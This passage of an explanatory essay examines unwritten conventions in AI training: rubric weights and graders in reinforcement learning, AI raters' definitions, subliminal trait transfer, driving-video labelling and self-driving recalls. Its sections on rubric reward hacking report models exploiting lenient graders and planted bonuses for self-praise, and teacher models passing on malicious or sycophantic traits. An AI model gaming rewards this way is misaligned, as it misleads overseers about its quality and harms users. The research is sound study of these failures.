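Written rules make such gaps easier to avoid, because a developer can generate examples for each rule, but the rules can still be incomplete. An example rule from Mu and colleagues requires replies about self-harm to contain an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. A reply could satisfy this rule and still give a US phone number to someone in another country.

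### Two weightings of one rubric

Later work replaced general rules with a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. A grader marks each criterion c as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

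reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The models also labelled each criterion, and the researchers turned the labels into numbers by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall".

The weights given to rubric criteria can affect which answer scores highest. Suppose someone who takes blood pressure tablets asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An emergency doctor and a family doctor agree on four criteria for judging the answer but weight them differently.

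| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Emergency doctor's weight | Family doctor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Met | Met | 4 | 4 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | Met | Not met | 4 | 2 |
| Asks which tablets the person takes | Not met | Met | 1 | 2 |
| Is short and free of jargon | Not met | Met | 1 | 2 |

With the emergency doctor's weights, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. The family doctor's weights reverse the scores. Both answers explain the effect on blood pressure, so the ranking depends only on whether urgent symptoms outweigh the last two criteria combined. The emergency doctor may be thinking of the rare reader whose headache is dangerous. The family doctor may think that the right advice depends on the tablets, and that people skip long lists of warnings. The rubric records the weights but not the reasons for them. Training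 on the emergency doctor's weights would encourage a model to list warnings, and training on the family doctor's would encourage it to ask questions.

Giving every criterion equal weight doesn't avoid the problem. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released for testing chatbots, a model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher than one trained on scores given without a rubric. But how much each criterion counts then depends on the grader, and is not written down anywhere.

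Experts can also set weights that do not match their priorities. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that a panel of five GPT-5.5 personas rated as less essential. The mismatch may reflect how GPT-5.5 rates criteria instead of a mistake by the experts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that a benchmark's official importance weights made the ranking of answers less accurate than equal weights did in four of ten settings and made no difference in two.

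Other researchers have found that weights matter less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that changing how scores were combined brought no consistent improvement once the criteria were fixed. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, reports that GPT-5.4 stayed in first place under every weighting tried. But a benchmark averages over many tasks, so reversals on single answers can cancel out. In training, each answer gets its own reward, and the effects of a weighting that favours the same feature on every prompt can accumulate.

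### Choosing and applying the criteria

The choice of criteria probably matters more than the weights. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the same model wrote three rubrics for each programming task from the same instructions. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports very low agreement among AI evaluators that each wrote their own rubric. Giving them a shared list of headings, with no criteria under them, more than doubled their agreement.

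People also made many such choices in building HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one point above another, and proposes deriving criteria from medical guidelines instead.

Raters using the same criteria may apply them differently. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgments of whether a reply met a given criterion. Two to five physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Agreement ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1, the model HealthBench uses for grading.

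Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 per cent to the individual case. That figure overstates the disagreement, because it includes real differences in quality between replies.

The wording and length of the criteria together explained only about 1 per cent of the disagreement, although criteria that called for a value judgment produced more disagreement than factual ones. Missing information had a clearer effect. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, but they did not change when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Rewriting the criteria would therefore settle few of these disputes, while supplying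 the missing information might settle more.

An AI grader may make disputed cases look settled. If half of physicians would accept a reply and half reject it, a developer who collects many human judgments can see the split. If a single AI grader always accepts such replies, the reward is consistent, and accepting them becomes a convention that nobody chose.

### What the rubric does not score

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. They checked the grading with a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

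With the weak grader, the trained model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The grader had often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or merely implied what it required. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

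Better grading did not fix the gaps in the rubric. The panel compared the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. Its members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher on completeness, 0.85 points lower on factual correctness and nearly three points lower on conciseness.

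The rubrics' contents suggest a reason. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that require checking the facts or penalise something undesirable carried 8.6 per cent. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. With these weights, a longer answer has more chances to earn points and few chances to lose them.

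Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric, so they cannot say how much of the decline this imbalance caused. The panel's judgments without a rubric also depend on their own conventions, perhaps including a preference for short answers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) offers some support from a different experiment. It inserted false statements into medical answers and found that the original and corrupted versions were more likely to tie when the rubric had fewer criteria.

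Researchers need to control a grader's hidden preference to show that it can change a model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a required format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with each bonus and with none.

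The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were the bonus for blessings in a general instruction-following dataset and the bonus for formatting in the medical one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced those features there, so training had little to reinforce. The model learned features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without a bonus.

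This experiment is close to a comparison of two models that differ only in a convention, which is the test that released chatbots lack. It gives good evidence of a hidden objective in the weak sense. However, the bonus was unusually large, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score exceeded 0.5. A grader's natural preferences may be much weaker. The experiment also did not test whether the model would find new ways to earn the bonus when the usual one was unavailable.

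### AI raters and their own definitions

An AI rater has learned what words like "toxic" usually mean before it sees a developer's definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), by three researchers at the California Institute of Technology, gives the example of "you are awful at this". A moderator of an online game might call it toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

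In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez tested nine language models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how closely the explanation resembled the official definition. Closer resemblance was associated with more accurate labels, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for how difficult each collection was.

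Supplying the official definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. Across several kinds of prompt with definitions, examples or both, the models corrected 34.8 per cent of the mistakes they had made without them. They corrected 20.8 per cent of the mistakes in which they had reported more than 90 per cent confidence.

The definitions did affect the models' labels, though. When Casanova and colleagues swapped in a definition from another collection, the models flagged too few comments under narrow definitions of hate speech, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under the broadest ones, by 9 to 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent throughout, so a developer can't rely on it to detect a wrong definition.

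AI raters therefore seem to combine the definition they receive with the one they have learned. It is harder to tell how far they depart from the written definition, because Casanova and colleagues counted mistakes against human annotators' labels. If those annotators had conventions of their own, a model that followed the written definition exactly would sometimes be marked wrong. One substituted definition, from a collection of Fox News comments, led to slightly higher accuracy than the official ones. The models were also much less capable than today's best, which may follow definitions more closely.

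### Traits that pass between models

An AI rater may influence a model through more than its definitions. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to it. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the original 2025 experiments, in which researchers gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal. Numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers made students more likely to give unethical or dangerous ones, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

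The effect depended on the teacher and student having very similar networks, such as two versions of the same base model. A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that gives a model a preference for owls can also slightly alter which numbers it writes. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to write those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, and it also acquires some of the preference for owls. In a network with different weights, the same number patterns may have no connection to owls.

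The effect may be fragile even between similar models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all of a model's weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues studied small open models and could not examine the training of OpenAI's models, which had shown the effect reliably.

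*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI rater can pass on a trait through its grades alone. An ordinary student model wrote number sequences, and a judge model that "loved" a particular animal picked the better and worse sequence for each prompt. Training the student on the judge's choices increased its preference for the animal, and training it on the reversed choices reduced that preference. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B.

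In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a more typical training method, in which the student received only a score for each of its own outputs. They found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, but the effects were small. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 per cent and hardly affected which animal the student chose. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

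Using a rater from another model family therefore seems sensible. OpenAI used one of its own models as the grader for its rule-based rewards, so the student and judge in such a system may well share a starting point. But both experiments scored a text by the probability the judge assigned to it, whereas a rubric grader usually gives a verdict on each criterion. It is unclear whether a trait can pass through those verdicts.

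Building the student on a different model does not give complete protection either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses a model to select comparisons from an existing preference dataset. From 740,000 ordinary pairs, the researchers chose 25,000 that favoured sycophancy according to the model's calculations. Effects of this kind carry over to students built on other models. A developer who lets an AI rater decide which data to keep could therefore pass on the rater's preferences even if the rater writes none of the data.

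### How far inspection helps

One advantage of rubrics is that people can inspect, revise and test written rules, while a thumbs-up leaves no record of the rater's reason. Mahmoud and colleagues needed the written criteria to calculate that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded inclusion. OpenAI says it can update rule-based rewards quickly when its policies change, whereas human ratings collected under an old policy may need replacing.

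Rubrics and AI raters also make testing easier. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench-style criteria to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, then repeated the analysis without the criteria that reward telling people to seek care. Researchers could not remove a single reason from a set of human preferences as cleanly. Developers can also try several plausible definitions on the same examples, as Casanova and colleagues recommend, and see how much an AI rater's labels change.

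The reply works better for the written criteria and weights than for how a grader applies them, because physicians can still disagree about a clear criterion and a model can misapply one. Developers can find such problems only by checking the grader's decisions, much as OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing outputs.

Missing criteria are even harder to spot, because a reader has to think of something that isn't there. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step so that a model can't rely on one fixed template. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add one that the rubric lacks.

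Inspecting rubrics for defects is also less reliable than it sounds. Aich and colleagues planted known defects in good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify them. It gave the right diagnosis 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as free of defects. A simple statistical classifier identified 75 per cent of the defects, but unlike Claude, it could compare each damaged rubric with the original.

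All of these checks require access to the rubric, and most also require the grader. If a developer keeps both private, as xAI did with its instructions to tutors, the conventions remain undocumented for everyone outside the company.

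## What are people who label driving video told to do?

Developers of self-driving cars rarely publish the instructions they give to labellers. But a few research teams have released theirs, and people who do or manage labelling at companies have described the work to researchers and journalists.

### Marking objects and judging driving

What labellers mark depends on how the driving system works. Many systems use separate stages to detect the objects around the car, predict how they will move and plan a path. The detection stage learns from labelled objects. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service and shares some of its data with researchers, labels cars, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, construction cones and lane markers, among other things. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, described a similar design in a 2021 talk, transcribed by pharath in *post Tesla AI day 2021*. In that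 design, a network turned images from eight cameras into the three-dimensional positions of curbs, signs, traffic lights and cars.

An end-to-end system turns sensor data directly into driving actions. It learns mainly by imitating recorded driving, so it needs fewer object labels. If the recorded drivers often exceed the speed limit, the system can learn to speed from the recordings alone. But people may still choose the recordings and judge whether the driving in them is good.

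*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's raters judge responses to rare situations, such as a scooter falling near the car. A rater picks three possible paths from a short list generated by a model. Each path starts with 10 points, and the rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, such as hesitation. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

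Under these rules, a path whose only fault is breaking a traffic law scores 8, the same as a legal path with both needless braking and hesitation. Read literally, the rules also give 8 to a path whose only fault is a collision, though raters presumably go lower in practice. Raters may deduct extra points when a path has several faults, but the scheme does not specify how many points, so an unwritten convention could develop.

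Waymo uses the scores to evaluate driving models. A model's planned path gets the score of the rated path it best matches, reduced if the match is loose. A path far from all three rated paths gets a 4, even if it would have worked well. The result therefore depends on which paths the raters chose as well as how they scored them, much as a chatbot's reward model depends on which replies were compared.

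Models can also be trained on the raters' judgments. Poutine, a model submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, used this score as its reward and did best among the entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail. AutoVLA, which was trained to stay close to the path the car actually took, scored lower, but the two models also had different training data.

### Small decisions in a specification

The appendix to *Mixed Signals* (2025), a research dataset of lidar scans, contains the full specification for its annotators. Lidar uses lasers to record the surroundings as a cloud of points, and the annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around vehicles and pedestrians.

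| Question | Rule in the specification | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Does a car's box include its side mirrors? | Yes, but not its antenna | That a car is as wide as its mirrors |
| Should annotators label an object that cameras show but lidar barely detects? | Only if it has at least 10 lidar points | To ignore objects with fewer points |
| How many boxes do a pedestrian and a stroller need? | One for both | To treat the two as one pedestrian |

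Other teams answer these questions differently. *Annotation Instructions*, a manual from the annotation company Kognic, gives an example rule that leaves side mirrors out of the box. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has a separate class for strollers. Its guidelines also put a bicycle's rider inside the bicycle's box, as *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) notes. Each choice is reasonable, but combining them can cause trouble. A planner designed for boxes that include mirrors could leave too little room if the detector learned from boxes without them.

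ASAM, a standards organisation, warns that such differences could cause casualties when two automated driving systems meet in a complex situation. ASAM has an interest in this because it publishes its own labelling standard.

Someone who hasn't read a dataset's specification can easily mistake a rule for an error. *Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) mentions a dataset whose annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area, so a car parked there without a box might look like an oversight. Ma and colleagues relabelled part of another dataset, PandaSet, because many of its boxes matched nothing visible in the camera images. They treat those boxes as flaws. Some may be, but others could follow a rule like the one in the *Mixed Signals* specification, which tells annotators to label objects that only the lidar can detect.

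Even this detailed specification gives conflicting instructions for unclear objects. Its general rules tell annotators not to label them, but its rules for boxes recommend an "unsure" category that is missing from the list of categories. The table for edge cases is empty. Annotators who couldn't identify an object had to choose between the two rules, and the document does not record what they did.

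In the appendix, the published definitions count electric bikes as bicycles, but the annotators' instructions list them with motorcycles. A researcher who read only the definitions could therefore misunderstand the labels.

Some of the rules may not have come from the dataset's creators. The specification is a form with a column for the default that applies if the customer gives no answer, so an annotation company can supply a convention that its customer never considered.

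### What annotation experts report

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial work, which they report in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (November 2025). They held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, and identified 18 types of annotation error in three groups.

| Group | Types of error | Examples |
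|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 6 | Missing details about an object; unusual cases left out |
| Accuracy | 5 | Wrong class; badly fitted box; insufficient guidance |
| Consistency | 7 | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators not knowing the purpose |

"Error" has a broader meaning here than in Harvey and colleagues' scheme, since many of these problems begin with the instructions. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that guidelines had not strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. It was also unclear whether a person on a scooter counted.

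Suppose the guidelines tell labellers to mark relevant pedestrians, and a video shows someone waiting at a bus stop. One labeller might leave the person out because they are standing still, and another might include them because they could step into the road. If the whole team leaves such people out, the model may learn not to report them.

Adding more rules also makes guidelines harder to remember. An expert at an annotation company said labellers should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Labellers who can't remember a written rule may fall back on habit. The same expert said the company frequently revised its clients' guidelines to make the work more efficient, so a client's copy may not match the rules labellers follow.

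Carmakers' requirements also sometimes reach annotators incomplete or altered, according to one interviewee. Another, who worked for a carmaker, said that teams doing their own annotation might explain the details in meetings instead of writing them down, and that people easily forget these details. A third had used a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams.

Labellers often don't know what their labels are for, which makes it harder to decide ambiguous cases. One machine learning expert reported that annotators said they could do better work if they knew the purpose. For example, an expert at a carmaker warned that underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance, so a labeller who knew about that use would have reason to draw a larger box when the object's edges are unclear.

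The study is better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are. Saeeda and colleagues chose experts for their experience and removed any problem that came up three times or fewer. They did not measure how any labelling rule affected a model.

### What Tesla's labellers say

Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers in 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. The workers had labelled video for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. One said a person could spend months labelling only lane lines and curbs.

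Seven workers told Business Insider that Tesla sometimes seemed to take a relaxed view of road rules. Some said the company had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. A former worker quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* described "a driver-first mentality" and suggested that Tesla wanted the car to drive like a human rather than a robot following rules.

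Several workers described such instructions, which is fair evidence that the instructions existed. The former worker's explanation for them is less certain, because the worker introduced it with "I think" and labellers often don't know the purpose of their work. Tesla might have had a narrower reason, such as leaving the signs to another team.

The instruction could affect a car in different ways. If a detection system never learned to recognise the signs, the car's planner could not take them into account. An end-to-end system could learn an illegal turn directly from a clip of one if labellers marked the clip as good driving. In neither case would the car need to have a goal of breaking the law.

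In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based partly on interviews with nine former Tesla labellers. They had reviewed clips from cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires a driver's supervision. Tesla's labellers annotate examples of good and bad driving and report problems to engineers.

Five of them said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One reported seeing a car travel at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Another said Teslas regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after the company introduced "Mad Max", a mode that allows more aggressive driving.

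Treating speeding as a low priority is different from telling labellers to approve of it, but training may leave a behaviour in place if engineers seldom correct it. The labellers' accounts can't show where the speeding came from. The system may have copied human drivers, and "Mad Max", a mode Tesla introduced deliberately, could explain some of the clips.

Publicity also influenced which problems labellers worked on. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project began after a video showed light from a passenger's watch blinding a camera and shutting down FSD. Business Insider had earlier reported, according to InsideEVs, that Tesla told labellers to prioritise problems experienced by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and by people who posted videos of their drives.

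Tesla also concentrated labelling on places where it planned to show off its cars. Before it unveiled a robotaxi at a film studio in October 2024, labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating curbs and road markings on the route, according to two former employees. Labellers did similar work before the company launched a robotaxi service in Austin. A convention about which clips to label can therefore make a system look more capable than it would be on other roads, even if every label is correct.

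All this testimony has limits. Most of the workers were anonymous, and Reuters did not see the videos they described. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. Labellers saw only the clips assigned to them, so their impressions can't establish how often the cars speed.

No one has measured the instructions' effect on the cars. Researchers could compare how often cars turn on red at junctions with and without the sign, using software from before and after the instruction. But other changes between software versions could affect the result, and only Tesla could easily train two versions that are identical except for this instruction.

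### The case for driving like a human

It makes sense to want a car to drive somewhat like a person, because other road users expect traffic to flow in familiar ways, and a car that brakes for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind it. Waymo's raters deduct points for overly cautious braking and overreacting to distant road users. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a cyclist approaches from the left and the best path continues at a moderate speed. A model that planned to go much more slowly lost points.

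Strict obedience to rules can also be dangerous. Xu and colleagues note that a car may reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency, although a common automated measure would penalise it heavily. At roadworks, a worker may direct traffic in a way that the signs and markings would normally forbid.

These arguments are a weaker justification for ignoring "No Turn on Red" signs. Obeying one usually means only a short wait, and cities often put them where turning cars could hit pedestrians or where drivers have a poor view. A labelling convention of ignoring the signs could also affect every car that runs the software, not just one driver's decision at one junction.

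A developer can also discourage needless braking without encouraging illegal turns. Waymo scores the two separately and publishes the deduction for each, so outsiders can object if they think 2 points is too little for breaking the law. They had no chance to object to the instructions that Tesla's workers describe, although Tesla has had to recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs, as many human drivers do.

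## What do self-driving recalls show about hidden conventions?

When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US law requires it to describe the defect and the remedy in a Part 573 report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If the defect is in driving software, the report may reveal a rule that the company had never published.

None of the reports on the six recalls below lists an instruction to annotators as the cause. Only Tesla filled in the form's field for the cause. Waymo entered "NR", meaning "not reported", in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and left the field blank for its other three recalls.

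| Recall | Vehicles | Kind of rule | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, rolling stops (2022) | 53,822 | Designed feature | The feature and its seven conditions |
| Waymo, utility poles (2024) | 672 | Score, plus a missing map label | "NR" |
| Waymo, chains and gates (2025) | 1,212 | Unclear | "NR" |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | 3,067 | Category used by a designed feature | Blank |
| Waymo, flooded roads (2026) | 3,791 | Response to a detected hazard, origin unclear | Blank |
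| Waymo, freeway construction (2026) | 3,871 | Ranking of hazards, perhaps also a category | Blank |

The companies don't use these terms, so the third column is an interpretation of what they describe.

### A feature that Tesla designed

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes its rule in the most detail. A function called "rolling stop" let cars with the beta version of Full Self-Driving pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the setting was on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, the car had a clear enough view, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

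Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The company said it knew of no related collisions or injuries. In its report, Tesla did not cite imitation of human drivers as the reason for the function.

Engineers had specified this behaviour, so it was not a hidden objective in either sense. Someone who saw a Tesla do this could reasonably have suspected that the system had learned it from human drivers, or from labellers who approved of such clips, because Tesla's labellers have described instructions to ignore other signs.

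A designed rule may produce more clearly defined behavior than a learned habit. A system that had learned rolling stops from recordings would probably roll through at a range of speeds, and occasionally with a pedestrian nearby. Tesla's function had a fixed maximum speed and a list of conditions. The company could switch it off with an update, whereas removing a learned habit might take new training data or a separate rule to block it.

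Even so, this feature may have depended on labels. Tesla does not define "relevant" pedestrians, and annotators in Saeeda and colleagues' study had disagreed about what "relevant" meant. If Tesla's software learned relevance from labelled video, the way labellers interpreted the word would have affected when a car could roll through.

### A damage score and a missing road edge

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo, such a collision could happen only if four things were true together:

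- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score. The name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would help a car distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block. Engineers could have assigned a score to each class of object, or the system could have learned scores from crash data or from people's ratings. An annotation convention could have caused the error only if people's judgments were involved. For example, raters with no instructions about thin upright objects might have scored poles and saplings alike.

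The missing road edge is closer to a labelling problem, because a road edge on a map is a label attached to a place. Waymo said it would add a hard edge to the map near poles to meet its "specifications". This suggests that the specifications already required one, in which case Harvey and colleagues would class the omission as an error rather than an ambiguity. But Waymo may have revised the specifications after the collision, and it does not say whether people or software had drawn the edges.

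Because the collision required all four conditions, correcting either the score or the map should have been enough to prevent it. Waymo sensibly corrected both, so we can't tell from the recall how much a better map would have helped by itself.

### School buses as "priority vehicles"

The school bus recall shows how a reasonable category can lead to dangerous driving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the company had designed its system to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A Waymo car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software might then determine that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

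Moving out of the way makes sense when a city bus is trying to leave its stop, but when a school bus is loading, other vehicles have to stay where they are so that children can cross. A category that includes both kinds of bus is safe only if another rule takes over when the school bus's signals are on.

The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The new predictions caused the system to classify itself as impeding a priority vehicle during some encounters with school buses. Waymo doesn't explain which predictions changed. Perhaps the old method predicted that a loading bus would stay put, so there was nothing to impede, while the new one sometimes predicted that the bus would pull away.

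Anyone who checked the category on the road before August might therefore have found nothing wrong. A labelling convention could likewise have no noticeable effect until engineers changed another part of the system, so they would need to repeat any test of its effects after every major release.

The first event Waymo later linked to the defect was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

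NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation, prompted by a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and passed close to students getting off. This also happened on 22 September. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

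Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the timing gives it less support than it seems to, because American schools return from summer break in August or September. The cars would have met many more stopped school buses just as the new software arrived. Waymo refers to "increased rates" of events without saying whether it counted them per encounter, per mile or per week. To rule out the school calendar, investigators would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the release.

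Waymo writes that the system "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". This sounds like a goal in the strong sense, because a system that predicts whether it is in the way and moves to avoid it is acting on an outcome. Waymo's engineers deliberately gave it that aim, but they apparently did not intend the aim to take priority over waiting for the bus, and the updated software no longer gives it that priority. The problem resembles a badly weighted rubric, in which each criterion is sensible but the balance between them is wrong.

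The recall does not establish a hidden objective, even in the weak sense, because Waymo's account contains no evidence that training rewarded driving past school buses. Annotators may have had no part in the defect. Labelling the vehicles as school buses would have been correct, and prediction systems can learn from what road users did next in a recording, without anyone labelling their intentions.

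### Incidents after the update

A week after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had made one. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the email, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

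On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the update was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo says it completed the update. The filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

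Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) also reports this reply in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* and adds that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns.

Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it greatly reduced the problem. Waymo's first known event was eight weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update. Suppose schools were open for 8 weeks in the first period and 35 in the second. One incident a week before the update and one every four weeks afterwards would give 8 incidents before and about 9 after. A larger fleet would raise the later count further.

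Waymo's figure is hard to interpret too. Schools were closed for part of the time since March, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras to catch drivers who pass them. The Atlanta reports depended on witnesses.

The later incidents show that the update did not solve the whole problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will try to determine their causes. The priority-vehicle feature may still have caused some of them, but at least one seems to have had a different cause.

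### A label given live

That incident happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

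The car then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. No crash occurred.

The worker was doing an annotator's job, but the label went straight to a car instead of into a training set with thousands of others. No second rater was there to disagree, and the mistake had consequences within seconds.

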